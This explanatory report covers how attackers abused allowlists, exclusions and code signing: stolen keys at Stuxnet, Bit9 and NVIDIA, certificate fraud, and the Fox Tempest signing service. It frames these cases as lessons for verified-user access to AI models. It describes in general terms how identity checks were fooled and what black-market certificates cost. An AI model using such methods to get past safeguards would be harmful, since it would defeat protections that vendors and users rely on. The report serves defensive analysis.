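# How attackers have abused allowlists, code signing and trusted exceptions in security products, and what this suggests for verified-user access to AI models

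## What are allowlists, code signing and trusted exceptions, and why do security products need them?

Security products such as antivirus programs, email filters and firewalls inspect files, messages and network traffic, and block what looks harmful. Nearly all of them also let some items through with little or no inspection because someone has already decided to trust them. An allowlist (older texts say "whitelist") is a list of programs, senders, addresses or users that a security control lets through. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software, which shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. An exclusion is a setting that stops a security product from inspecting a given folder, program or source.

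An attacker can try to get past such a product by making something harmful look harmless, or by making it pass for, or travel with, something the product already trusts. Some AI companies now apply the same kind of trust to people. Under verified-user access, users who pass an identity and purpose check get a more capable model or lighter safeguards. Similar arrangements in security products have a long record of failures.

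### Why a product cannot question everything

Suppose a company's computers hold one million harmless files and 100 malicious ones, and its antivirus program catches every malicious file but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A full scan produces 1,100 alarms, of which 1,000, or about 91%, are false. Better detection of malware would not help, because the program already catches all of it. Either someone examines each alarm or the program blocks 1,000 files that people need for their work. After a few weeks of this, most people would stop reading the warnings.

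Real products have false-alarm rates far below 0.1%. In its *Endurance Test* (2016), the German testing laboratory AV-TEST ran 33 products against 7.7 million clean files over 14 months. The worst consumer product raised 98 false alarms during system scans, or about 13 per million files (0.001%). But that rate already includes the benefit of allowlists, so it is not evidence that inspection alone would be accurate enough. AV-TEST explained that all the products keep databases of fingerprints of known clean files, and query an online database when they find a file they do not recognise. The laboratory's own collection of clean files stood at just under 40 million and grew by tens of thousands a day.

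AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tested 20 consumer products in March 2026 for its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) and counted between 2 and 54 false alarms for each, with an average of 14. The testers warned that false alarms can rise when a computer is offline, because the product can no longer reach the online allowlist. They also penalise products that detect more malware by raising more false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV shared the best protection rate, 99.98%, but both missed the top award because they had wrongly flagged 19 clean programs.

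One customer's report of a false alarm can create a great deal of engineering and support work, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), and the alarm itself sometimes causes data loss or disables a system. The same appendix notes that false-alarm tests seldom find errors on the most widely used files, because vendors have usually allowlisted those files or fix the error very quickly. Most of the errors therefore affect obscure and new software. When challenged over an alarm, some vendors replied that the program was too new to be on their allowlist yet. AV-Comparatives rejects that excuse, but it shows how much the products depend on their allowlists.

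### Allowlists and exclusions

An allowlist can be strict or loose. Under a strict one, only listed programs can run. In the US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) contrast this with antivirus software, which blocks known bad activity and permits the rest. They consider the strict approach significantly better at stopping previously unseen malware. But it needs dedicated staff, and they judge it generally infeasible on home and small-office machines, which have no central management. Most products therefore use a looser allowlist, where listed items skip inspection or get a lighter version, and the product still inspects everything else.

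Either way, the product needs a method of recognising what is on the list, and that method determines how far a match can be trusted. The entries for files in this table follow Sedgewick and colleagues.

| What the product matches | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File name | The file has the expected name | Whether it is the expected file, since anyone can copy a name |
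| Folder | The file sits in an approved place | Who put it there, unless only administrators can write to the folder |
| Cryptographic hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents) | The contents are identical to those of a file on the list | Whether the listed file has flaws |
| Publisher's signature | The file comes from whoever holds that publisher's signing key | Which of the publisher's programs it is, and whether it is an old version with known flaws |
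| Network or email address | Where the traffic seems to come from | Who is really sending it, and why |

Hash rules are more precise than publisher rules but take more work to maintain. Every update to a program changes its hash, so somebody has to add the new hash to the allowlist and remove the old one, or the updated program will not start. A publisher rule needs changing only when the organisation takes on a new publisher or a publisher changes its key, which makes the looser rule tempting. Many products also let an administrator name a "trusted updater", such as the program that installs patches, and automatically allowlist any file it adds or changes. This saves a lot of work, but it extends trust to files that nobody in the organisation has looked at.

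Exclusions are blunter. Microsoft's *Exclusions overview*, part of the manual for its Defender security products, lists the usual reasons for creating one: a false alarm, a slow computer, or an application that misbehaves when the security product monitors it. Administrators create some exclusions, while others come with the product. Defender skips certain operating-system files on every Windows machine. When an administrator gives a Windows server a role such as web server or print server, Defender also stops checking the associated files in real time, though other scans still cover them.

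An allowlist entry based on a hash covers one particular file, while a folder exclusion covers everything in the folder, including files added later. Exclusions can also have wider effects than their creators expect. In Defender, excluding a program from antivirus checks also stops the product's network protection from inspecting that program's traffic. Microsoft warns that an exclusion "creates a protection gap" and tells administrators to find the cause of the problem before adding one. An exclusion doesn't automatically expire when the problem it was created to solve goes away. Sophos' *Using exclusions safely* asks customers to keep each exclusion as specific as possible and to check whether they still need old ones.

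### How code signing works

An allowlist kept by one company cannot cover all the software in the world. Code signing lets a computer recognise a publisher it has never met, because a third party has checked the publisher's identity. That third party is a certificate authority (CA), a company that checks who a publisher is and issues the certificate tying that identity to a key. CAs follow common rules, set out in the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026). The process runs as follows:

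1. The publisher creates two mathematically linked keys. With the private key, which it keeps secret, it makes signatures. With the public key, anyone can check them. Whoever holds the private key can sign as that publisher, so since June 2023 the rules have required publishers to keep it in tamper-resistant hardware.
2. The publisher applies to a CA. For an organisation, the CA confirms that it legally exists, that its address is real, and that the person applying has authority to do so. The CA may rely on a government register, a reputable database, a site visit, or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. A stricter grade, called extended validation, also requires evidence that the organisation has real premises and does business.
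3. The CA issues the certificate. Certificates issued since 1 March 2026 last at most 460 days.
4. The publisher computes a hash of the finished program and signs the hash with the private key. The signature and the certificate then travel with the program.
5. A timestamp authority can add a timestamp, a trusted record of when the publisher signed the file. This keeps the signature valid after the certificate expires, so that old software does not stop working every year or so.
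6. The user's computer recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and traces the certificate back to a CA that the maker of the operating system trusts. It can also check whether the CA has withdrawn the certificate. Windows warns the user if the signature is missing or invalid.

If all this succeeds, the user knows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) says the signature also identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed", who may have been the publisher or a thief.

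A valid signature does not guarantee that software is safe to run, as Microsoft (2013) told its customers. The CA checks the publisher, and one certificate can cover any number of programs, including ones the publisher has not yet written. An honest company can sign a program that has a dangerous flaw, and the signature will still be valid.

If a certificate turns out not to deserve trust, the CA can revoke it by giving public notice that it should not be trusted from a stated date onward. The CA/Browser Forum rules require a CA to do this within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone else has the private key, or reasonable assurance that the certificate was used to sign "Suspect Code", which includes code with serious vulnerabilities as well as malware.

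The revocation date that a CA states matters because signatures timestamped before it remain valid. Suppose a thief copies a publisher's key on 1 March and uses it to sign and timestamp malware on 1 April, and the CA finds out on 1 June. If the CA dates the revocation to 1 June, the malware keeps its valid signature. If the CA dates it to 1 March, the malware fails the check, but so does every legitimate program the publisher signed in March, April and May. Under the rules, the CA should prefer the earliest date of suspected theft, but it may delay revocation if a supplier such as an operating-system maker asks it to because sudden revocation would do widespread damage. If nobody revokes the certificate, the timestamped malware can keep passing the check indefinitely. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that CAs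 had revoked fewer than a fifth of the certificates they found on malicious files.

### Four ways the trust fails

Attackers have beaten these arrangements in four ways, and each defeats a different part of the check.

Sometimes attackers steal the private key of a real publisher whose certificate was properly issued by a certificate authority. Stuxnet, the sabotage malware discovered in 2010, carried signatures made with stolen keys.

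Attackers sometimes trick a CA into issuing them a genuine certificate by applying under the name of a real firm or setting up a shell company. The key belongs to them from the start, so there is no theft for a publisher to notice.

It is hard to say how common each of these is. In a study presented in February 2026, Zhao and colleagues gathered about 3.2 million signed Windows files that were malicious or unwanted. Publicly trusted CAs had issued 23,252 of the certificates on them. The researchers traced 284 certificates to stolen keys and 318 to stolen or invented identities, but could not assign the other 22,650 to either group. Their labels rely on the reasons that CAs publish when they revoke a certificate, so the sample is probably a poor guide to certificates that no CA revoked. The counts of 284 and 318 don't show that the two methods are about equally common.

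Attackers can also misuse things that are trusted. They may bring a genuine, validly signed program onto the machine and exploit a flaw in it, use administrative tools that are already there, or put their files in a folder that the security product is configured to ignore. A stricter identity check doesn't prevent this, because the identity is genuine. The classification by Zhao and colleagues has no category for these attacks because they studied malicious files that carry signatures, whereas here the signed file is legitimate.

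Finally, an attacker may merely claim a trusted identity by copying a name, label or address. This works poorly against code signing, because Windows normally warns of an unknown developer when a signature is malformed or doesn't match the file. About 1.3 million of the files in the same study had such signatures, often copied from other software. The tactic works when the product has nothing to check the claim against. For example, if a website skips its checks for any visitor whose software sends the name of a well-known search engine, an attacker can avoid those checks by sending the same name.

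Real attacks do not always fit one category. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, includes the compromise of the software company SolarWinds, where intruders inserted malware into its production process and the company then signed it with its own certificate. Zhao and colleagues count access to a publisher's signing machine as a form of key theft, but the SolarWinds case could equally be called hostile use of a trusted thing. That description seems better for choosing a defence, because the intruders did not need to remove the key, so storing it more securely would not have stopped them.

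## How were signing keys stolen, and what did the thieves gain?

A thief needs the private key, or at least access to a machine that can sign with it, although news reports of these thefts usually refer to a "stolen certificate".

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware designed to sabotage industrial equipment, most likely in Iran, by reprogramming its controllers. It included drivers, which run with the operating system's highest privileges, to hide its files on infected computers and USB sticks. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the earliest known version, from June 2009, had no signed drivers. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed a driver with a key belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reported the malware on 17 June, 143 days after the signing.

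Verisign, the certificate authority, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day another antivirus firm, ESET, identified a Stuxnet driver signed with a key from a second Taiwanese company, JMicron. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

ESET's *Why steal digital certificates* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) explained that the attackers benefited because Windows would install the driver without a warning and anyone who looked at the certificate would see nothing suspicious. A US government advisory, now on the cybersecurity agency CISA's website, also noted that Windows displayed no warning.

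Nobody can tell from Symantec's figures how much the signature helped Stuxnet spread. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the roughly 12,000 infections that Symantec traced, far more than the June 2009 version. But it was also the first version to exploit an unpatched flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, and Symantec had recovered few samples of the older version.

The investigators could only guess how the thieves got the keys from the two companies. Symantec suggested that someone might have physically entered the companies' offices and taken the keys, since both had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, considered an insider or Zeus, malware known to steal certificates. ESET doubted that Zeus was responsible because criminals used it for banking fraud, where they want website certificates, not code-signing ones.

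When the story broke, Kaspersky's researchers wrote on Securelist, the company's research site, that recalling Realtek's certificate wasn't feasible because an enormous amount of its software would stop working. Verisign did revoke it, and Realtek's drivers kept working. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that revocation only prevented the thieves from signing anything more, so the Stuxnet drivers they had already signed still loaded without a warning.

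### Bit9

Bit9 sold allowlisting software that let a computer run only approved programs. It had about 1,000 customers, including US government agencies and large defence, energy and financial companies, according to Security Magazine, which cited Reuters. On 8 February 2013, Brian Krebs revealed on KrebsOnSecurity that attackers had signed malware with one of Bit9's keys. Bit9's software trusted Bit9 as a publisher by default, so a protected computer would run anything that carried the company's signature.

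Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues reconstructed the attack for Symantec in *Hidden Lynx* (2013). They attributed it to a group that probably hacked for hire and that had infected ten legitimate websites to catch visitors from the organisations it was targeting. The dates below combine their reconstruction with what Bit9 told Krebs and its customers.

- 25 June to 10 July 2012: the group spreads malware through the websites. Selected defence companies get a special spying tool, as yet unsigned. The group stops when Microsoft patches the flaw it has been exploiting.
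- 13 July: the group has broken into Bit9 and has a copy of the spying tool signed with Bit9's key.
- 16 to 18 July: it resumes the attack with the signed tool and a different flaw, and compromises three organisations that use Bit9's product.
- Late July: the machine with the signing key goes offline and stays off until January.
- 29 January 2013: an outside party, not a customer, alerts Bit9.

The attackers broke into Bit9 through a common type of flaw in a public web server. They then stole login details for a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that held an old signing certificate. Bit9 told Krebs that an employee had started the machine in July (KrebsOnSecurity, *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012*, 2013). The company had not actively used the certificate since January 2012, but it was not due to expire until May 2013.

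Neither the web server nor the virtual machine ran Bit9's product. The company blamed an "operational oversight" and admitted, in a blog post that SecurityWeek quoted, "We simply did not follow the best practices we recommend to our customers". It also said that nobody had compromised the product itself. That seems to be true, but the product on the three customers' machines still trusted the malware because it carried Bit9's signature.

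Doherty and colleagues counted 32 files signed by the attackers, while the list that Bit9 gave to antivirus companies had about 33. The files included two kinds of remote-control malware and some attack scripts. Krebs found two of the listed files on a public scanning service, one signed on 13 July and the other on 25 July, both before the virtual machine went offline. If the attackers had copied the key, they could have kept signing files for months, so they may have only used it where it was stored. Two files are not enough to settle this, but the answer affects the choice of defence, because storage that prevents attackers from copying a key does not necessarily prevent them from using it there.

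The signed malware had existed for 200 days when Bit9 learned of it. Dark Reading's *Bit9's Delicate Disclosure Dance A Sign Of The Times* quotes Bit9 explaining that the virtual machine was switched off for most of that time, so nobody noticed the intrusion. This may explain the delay at Bit9, but the three customers' machines had been running the product throughout. The product did not detect the malware, and other security tools later caught it, as Bit9 acknowledged in Silicon UK's *Bit9 To Share Data On Certificate Hack*. Those tools were useful because they did not rely on Bit9's judgment of what was safe.

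Bit9 revoked the certificate, contacted all its customers and prepared an update that would make its product reject files signed with the stolen key. It declined to name the three victims, saying only that they were neither government bodies nor critical infrastructure. Symantec found some of the signed files at companies in the US defence industry.

### Why the attackers went to the issuer

Bit9's chief technology officer, Harry Sverdlove, told Krebs, "This wasn't a campaign against us, it was a campaign using us." He said the attackers came to Bit9 because they could not get at its customers directly. If so, the allowlist had worked, and the attackers went after the company that decided what was on it.

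Sverdlove had an obvious interest in this account, but Symantec, a competitor, came to a similar view. In a short article accompanying its longer study, *Hidden Lynx*, Symantec states flatly that Bit9's software blocked the attackers and that they then decided to compromise the protection system. In the study, Doherty and colleagues write only that the group "may have" realised during the first phase that Bit9 protected the organisations it was targeting. The inference rests mainly on timing. The attackers had an unsigned tool on 10 July and a signed one three days later, and they compromised three Bit9 customers within the following week. This makes the reading plausible, but it isn't direct evidence that the product had stopped an earlier attempt.

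There was a precedent in 2011, when attackers broke into RSA, whose SecurID tokens generated login codes for other companies' staff. Two months later hackers used information stolen from RSA against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to Firstpost's *Hackers breached security firm Bit9, then attacked its customers*. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, told KrebsOnSecurity that the defence contractors had been the real targets and that RSA's strong product had been an obstacle.

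Attackers have good reason to target a security supplier instead of its customers. Lockheed Martin spent millions on security, as Jaime Blasco of the security firm AlienVault pointed out to Dark Reading, and some of the security firms that supply such companies spend much less. Breaking into a supplier also gives an attacker a way into every other customer that trusts it. Bit9's key could have helped with an attack on any of about 1,000 organisations, but only three were affected, seemingly by the attackers' choice. All of Bit9's customers depended on the security of the forgotten virtual machine, though none of them could have found or protected it.

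A customer can limit the damage by running its own checks as well as relying on the supplier's. The intruder at Lockheed Martin had valid login details, but the company monitored what users did after they logged in and stopped the intruder before any data left the network. At the three Bit9 customers, a valid signature was enough for the malware to run.

### NVIDIA

In early 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole data from the US chip maker NVIDIA and published it. The leak included two code-signing certificates, and the first malware signed with them appeared one day later, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). The attackers at Bit9 had kept their access to themselves and used it sparingly, whereas the NVIDIA leak let any criminal sign malware, including many who could never have broken into NVIDIA.

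Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows accepts drivers signed with expired certificates. Microsoft intended this exception to keep genuine old drivers, and the computers that depend on them, working, but it also let in new malicious drivers.

Accounts differ on how exposed newer computers were. The trade-press article *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* describes a danger to older Windows systems, because later versions of Windows 10 require a stricter grade of certificate for drivers when Secure Boot, a startup protection, is on. ThreatDown warned that both NVIDIA certificates fell under an exception for older certificates, so Secure Boot would not necessarily help.

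Microsoft could have blocked the two certificates on every Windows computer, but ThreatDown expected it to hesitate because genuine NVIDIA drivers might stop working too. Kaspersky had raised the same objection in Realtek's case. In the meantime, a Microsoft executive published guidance for administrators on restricting which NVIDIA drivers their machines would load, but each organisation had to apply it itself.

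The thieves at both NVIDIA and Bit9 stole keys the companies no longer needed. Bit9 had stopped using its certificate six months before the break-in, and NVIDIA's newer one had been expired for more than three years. A company has little reason to watch a key it has retired, but the key is still valuable to a thief as long as other people's computers accept its signatures.

### How long stolen keys go unnoticed

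Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones because they tend to involve unusually capable attackers or prominent victims. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) examined a broader set of signed malware. It found examples going back to 2003, well before Stuxnet, and identified 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably compromised. Eight of the publishers confirmed the abuse, and five of them had not known about it until the researchers got in touch.

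Some attackers got their malware signed without stealing a key. Kim and colleagues studied one family of malware that infected software developers' computers and copied itself into the programs they were building. The developers then signed and distributed the infected programs. From 180 developers' machines, variants of this malware could reach 93,016 others, or about 517 for each developer's machine.

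The newest large measurement, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a sample of 3.2 million files. At least three antivirus engines had flagged each file on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of engines. About 96% of the signed files they initially collected came from one security company, so the sample partly reflects that company's customer base.

The researchers first used the reasons CAs had published for revoking certificates. CAs had revoked 3,309 of the publicly trusted certificates in the sample, but gave a specific reason for only 598. If the reason was a compromised key, the researchers recorded a theft. If the CA had withdrawn the holder's right to the certificate, they recorded identity fraud and checked a company database to see whether the firm was real. They then applied the same label to other certificates that had the same public key or a matching holder's name, if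 those had also signed malware.

That last step supplied 159 of the 284 certificates they attributed to key theft. The researchers tested it by hiding some of the labels and trying to recover them, and every label they recovered was correct. But the test relies on the CAs' reasons being right. Most certificates remained unclassified, so the results describe the thefts that a CA noticed and explained, plus others linked to them.

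With that caution, Zhao and colleagues found clear differences between the three methods:

| How attackers got the certificate | Certificates found on malware | Malware files signed | Average days from signing to first detection | Average number of engines that flagged a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stole a publisher's key | 238 | 7,010 | 66.04 | 36.96 |
| Used a real firm's identity to apply to a CA | 184 | 2,933 | 25.48 | 41.42 |
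| Invented an identity to apply to a CA | 114 | 1,071 | 39.47 | 34.44 |

Malware signed with a stolen key went undetected for more than two and a half times as long as malware signed under a stolen identity. Each stolen certificate also signed more malware, about 29 files on average, compared with 16 for certificates obtained under stolen identities and 9 for those obtained under invented ones. One likely reason is that a stolen certificate has a history of signing legitimate software. Kim and colleagues reported that antivirus programs often skip signed files, and that some use signing certificates as an allowlist.

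The signature may not be the whole explanation, however. Groups that can break into a software company are probably better than average at hiding their malware in other ways, and may use it against fewer victims. VirusTotal can only scan a file once it has a copy, so a file used against three companies can go unscanned for longer than one sent to thousands of people, even if both are equally easy to recognise. Slightly fewer engines also flagged malware signed under invented identities than malware signed with stolen keys. A valid signature did not prevent detection either, since about 37 engines eventually flagged the average file signed with a stolen key.

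The average of 66 days could well be too low for key theft as a whole. The sample leaves out any file that fewer than three engines flagged, and any theft that no CA recognised or that the researchers could not link to a known one. Stuxnet's signed driver went unreported for 143 days, and Bit9's attackers had 200 days. The latest reliable signing date on the malware is in April 2024, so the figures also mostly predate the June 2023 rule on hardware storage of keys.

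Zhao and colleagues also report that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still being used to sign harmless software after the theft, which they take as a sign that the victims had not noticed. That percentage does not correspond to a whole number of certificates out of 284, or out of the 238 found on malware, so it must describe some other group, presumably the certificates for which the researchers also had harmless files. The finding fits Kim and colleagues' report that most of the publishers they heard from had been unaware of the abuse. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner can keep signing as before.

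## How did criminals pass the identity checks for certificates?

Criminals who cannot steal a publisher's key can apply to a CA for a certificate of their own, under a name that isn't theirs.

### What a CA checks

A certificate authority (CA) can confirm that a company exists in minutes by checking a public register. Confirming that the applicant is authorized to act for the company is harder, because the CA has usually never dealt with the company and needs a way to contact it that the applicant does not control.

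The security company ReversingLabs reconstructed a 2019 case in which a CA approved an applicant posing as the co-founder of a real software business in London. The CA found the business in a public register or commercial database, emailed a code to the contact for its supposed web address, and gave another code in an automated phone call. But the applicant had registered that web address, which resembled the business's real one, and ReversingLabs thinks the phone number probably came from the applicant too. If so, both codes went to the applicant, and neither showed any connection to the business.

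The certificate arrived within days and was soon used to sign adware. ReversingLabs found that the same person or group had impersonated more than a dozen companies in this way, using each false identity to apply to as many CAs as possible. Some CAs even issued extended-validation certificates, which come with a hardware token sent by post.

A criminal can also pass the checks without impersonating anyone, by registering a shell company. The company exists, the applicant does act for it, and every answer the CA receives is true. To catch this, the CA would need to know what the applicant intends to sign, which its checks don't cover.

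The identity checks also do not establish whether a business has any use for a certificate. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), a malware analysis written by the AI model Claude, describes a malicious file signed with a new extended-validation certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. A real practice has premises and customers, so it would meet the extra requirements for extended validation, but it is unlikely to have had a signing key that someone could steal.

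Some criminals may use the identities of companies that have closed. In May 2024 criminals spread a banking trojan with an extended-validation certificate in the name of a software company that had closed in June 2023. CyberInsider takes this as a sign that they applied in the company's name after it had closed. However, certificates could last up to three years at the time, so the CA may have issued this one while the company was still trading.

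### Where the false identities came from

CAs told Zhao and colleagues that they often rely on local government data and global company databases, whose quality varies from country to country. The researchers suspect that criminals exploit these differences. Among certificates on malware, the most common countries were Russia, Armenia and Vietnam for invented identities, and the United Kingdom, Slovenia and Denmark for stolen ones. Several of these countries have few legitimate software publishers. Among certificates on harmless software, Slovenia ranked 35th, Vietnam 48th and Armenia 85th.

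Weak records could explain the cases in Armenia and Vietnam, because they make it easier to invent a company. They are a poor explanation for the United Kingdom. The London case suggests that good public records can also help criminals, since anyone can look up a real company in Britain's register and copy its details to impersonate it.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers classified the identities. They counted an identity as stolen if the company appeared in the OpenCorporates database, and as invented if it did not. A criminal's own British shell company would count as stolen if it was properly registered, while a real Armenian company missing from the database would count as invented. OpenCorporates covered 90% of a random sample of 50 companies, but a sample that small cannot show whether coverage is worse in particular countries. Each group also had fewer than 200 certificates,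 so one busy seller could move a country far up the ranking.

### The trade in 2017

Most malware authors did not need to fool a CA themselves, because they could buy a certificate from someone who had. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) searched 28 forums, four general black markets and dozens of other sites, and found four established vendors. All four sold the actual certificates, although the researchers had expected some to offer a signing service, where the customer hands over a file and gets it back signed.

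The vendors claimed that their certificates came directly from CAs and that each went to a single customer. One kept several company identities ready so that buyers could choose a name. Vendors often offered a free or cheap replacement if security companies blacklisted a certificate too soon. They did not worry about revocation because, in their experience, it "takes ages".

Many customers wanted to get past SmartScreen, a part of Windows that warns users about unfamiliar programs. An ordinary certificate was not enough, because SmartScreen also flagged programs from new publishers until they had built up a record of harmless software. Extended-validation certificates came with a good reputation from the start. One vendor also sold ordinary certificates that already had a good reputation, at twice the normal price.

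| Vendor | Period of forum activity | Ordinary certificate | Ordinary certificate with a reputation | Extended-validation certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2011–2015 | $1,000, less in bulk | Not listed | Not listed |
| B | 2016–2017 | $350 (from Comodo) or $500 (from Thawte) | By special request | $2,500 |
| C | 2016–2017 | Not listed | Not listed | $1,600, later $3,000 |
| D | 2017 | $400 | $800 | Not listed |

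Kozák and colleagues could not estimate each vendor's market share because the forum sales took place in private. They could observe some of vendor B's sales, however, because that vendor opened a web shop in August 2017 that displayed its stock. They checked the shop every five minutes for 104 days and counted 41 sales worth $16,150 at list prices. These figures exclude extended-validation certificates, which the shop supplied on request, and anything the vendor sold elsewhere. New stock often sold out within a day.

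The researchers also found good evidence that these certificates ended up on malware. The shop's owner had said that he used British companies. The researchers' separate malware collection contained five Thawte certificates issued to British companies during the 104 days, and all five dated from days when the shop added a Thawte certificate to its stock. The shop added only 11 Thawte certificates in that time, so if the dates were independent, the chance of all five matching would be below 1 in 10,000. All five companies were young, and some had existed for only about a month when they got their certificates. The researchers could not tell whether criminals had set up the companies or borrowed their names.

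Barysevich (2018), writing for the security company Recorded Future, also counted four certificate vendors since 2011, two of whom were still advertising to Russian-speaking hackers. The cheapest certificate he found cost $299, and one with extended validation and a SmartScreen reputation cost $1,599.

This trade seems to have overtaken theft by 2017. Kim and colleagues found that most of the certificates on malware up to 2014 were stolen. Kozák and colleagues had reliable signing dates for 603 certificates in their newer collection, and around 60% of the abused certificates had signed malware within a month of being issued. We would expect thieves to steal both new and old certificates, so a peak in the first month suggests that many went to criminals from the start. A speaker on signed malware at the CA/Browser Forum (2025) also talked mainly about impostor and shell companies, and a listener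 had to ask how common theft was.

### Applicants who came back

Zhao and colleagues found that criminals who had already obtained one certificate could often get another by applying under a slightly different name, even though industry rules require CAs to track anyone who has knowingly signed suspect code and to deny them new certificates.

Matching certificates by key and holder's name revealed 3,484 groups in which one party appeared to hold several certificates. These groups contained 13,747 certificates, or 59% of those in the sample from publicly trusted certificate authorities (CAs). In 1,255 groups, the certificates came from more than one CA. The names often differed only in capitalization, punctuation or the abbreviation for the type of company.

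These figures overstate the number of criminals who fooled a CA repeatedly. The groups include adware companies, which are often real businesses, and publishers who had several keys stolen. An honest company may also write its name differently on different forms.

In June 2021 antivirus programs detected malware signed with one group's certificate from the CA Sectigo, which then revoked the group's two earliest certificates. The group then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under false identities. The researchers report that Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of those, although the revocation rate they give for the group implies eight.

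In another group, 251 certificates issued under 89 names in 26 countries shared one public key. The CA Thawte issued nearly all of them. The software they signed belonged to InstallCore, an adware business that arranged certificates for its clients. Comparing the keys would have been enough to notice this, without investigating 89 companies.

Fraudulent applicants also tended to buy short certificates. One-year certificates made up 84.22% of those obtained under stolen or invented identities, compared with 29.25% of those on harmless software. DigiCert, a large CA, charged $539 for one year and $1,536 for three, so a criminal who expected to lose the certificate early had little reason to buy a longer one. But a request for one year would have been a weak warning sign. If 1 in 100 applicants were fraudulent, only about 3 in 100 of those asking for one year would be. The request is even less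 useful as a sign now that honest customers are buying short certificates too. According to the certificate reseller SignMyCode, DigiCert has offered only one-year plans since the maximum lifetime fell in early 2026.

Some CAs told the researchers that they had tried to flag suspicious identities from patterns of past abuse, with limited success.

### Fox Tempest

By 2025 criminals could buy the kind of signing service that Kozák and colleagues had looked for and not found. Microsoft calls the operators Fox Tempest. From at least May 2025 they signed other people's malware through Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own cloud service for software developers. Developers who pass the service's identity check can have files signed with certificates that last 72 hours. Fox Tempest's customers uploaded a file to a website and got it back signed, without having to pass any check or look after a key.

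Microsoft attributes more than 1,000 certificates and hundreds of tenants (separate areas for individual organisations in Microsoft's cloud) to the group. The company's lawsuit put the number of fraudulent tenants at more than 580, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026). Neither number is a count of the identity checks the operators passed. Each certificate lasts 72 hours, so someone signing files all year needs about 120 of them, and fewer than ten false identities could account for 1,000 certificates. But if every tenant had its own identity, the operators used hundreds of identities.

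It is not entirely clear how the operators passed the identity checks. Microsoft's threat researchers inferred from how detailed the checks are that the operators "very likely used stolen identities" from the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, which announced the lawsuit, mentions invented identities and impersonated organisations. The court's opinion adds shell companies and forged government identity documents. The operators may well have used all of these methods.

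Microsoft's low rate of certificate abuse in earlier data is weak evidence that its signing service checks identities well, because criminals had barely begun to test those checks. In the sample collected by Zhao and colleagues, which ends in 2024, Microsoft accounted for a much smaller share of abused certificates than of harmless ones, and the researchers suggested that it might be very good at preventing abuse. But Microsoft only introduced the service, then called Trusted Signing, that year.

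Microsoft saw four criminal groups, which it calls Vanilla Tempest, Storm-0501, Storm-2561 and Storm-0249, use signatures bought from Fox Tempest in break-ins. Vanilla Tempest, which spreads the Rhysida ransomware, became a customer as early as June 2025. It bought advertisements that led people searching for Microsoft Teams to a fake download page, where the installer carried a valid signature. Microsoft also used cryptocurrency payments to link the service to criminals who deploy the INC, Qilin and Akira ransomware. Victims included hospitals, schools, government bodies and financial firms.

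Microsoft had been tracking the group since September 2025. It revoked more than 200 certificates that October, closed fraudulent accounts and strengthened its checks, but the court found that the revocations had not stopped the operators. In February 2026 they replaced the website with ready-made virtual machines at an outside hosting company, where customers could upload files for signing. Microsoft says this improved the operators' security and made the service easier to use. It also reports that they tried to move to another company's signing service.

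The investigators then targeted the business as well as its certificates. A "cooperative source" bought and tested the service for Microsoft in February and March, according to court documents cited by The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft sued on 5 May and received a court order three days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*. Microsoft seized the website, disabled hundreds of virtual machines and removed about 1,000 accounts. When undercover investigators tried to buy another certificate, the seller told them the service no longer worked properly and hinted at moving elsewhere, according to Axios' *Microsoft disrupts service selling fake certificates to ransomware gangs*.

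Criminals could still get certificates from other issuers. Rogue Authority's *The password manager waits for START* (2026), another analysis by Claude, describes a fake password manager signed on 14 October 2026, five months after the seizure. Sectigo had issued the extended-validation certificate two weeks earlier in the name of a second small Norwegian company, most likely without that company's involvement. Nothing in the analysis connects this case to Fox Tempest.

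### Did stricter vetting raise the attackers' costs?

Steven Masada, head of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, told reporters that taking away the service made it "harder and more expensive for these criminals to operate". CAs make a similar argument for extended validation. The prices support this somewhat, though less than they first appear to.

Vendor B provides the best comparison because it sold both grades of certificate at the same time. Its extended-validation certificate cost $2,500, five times the price of its ordinary Thawte certificate and seven times that of its Comodo one. The price included a SmartScreen reputation, for which vendor D charged an extra $400. Subtracting that $400 from the gap between the two grades leaves $1,600 to $1,750, which had to cover the CA's higher fee, the hardware token, delivery and the vendor's profit, as well as the trouble of passing a stricter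 check. The stricter check itself probably added much less than $1,600.

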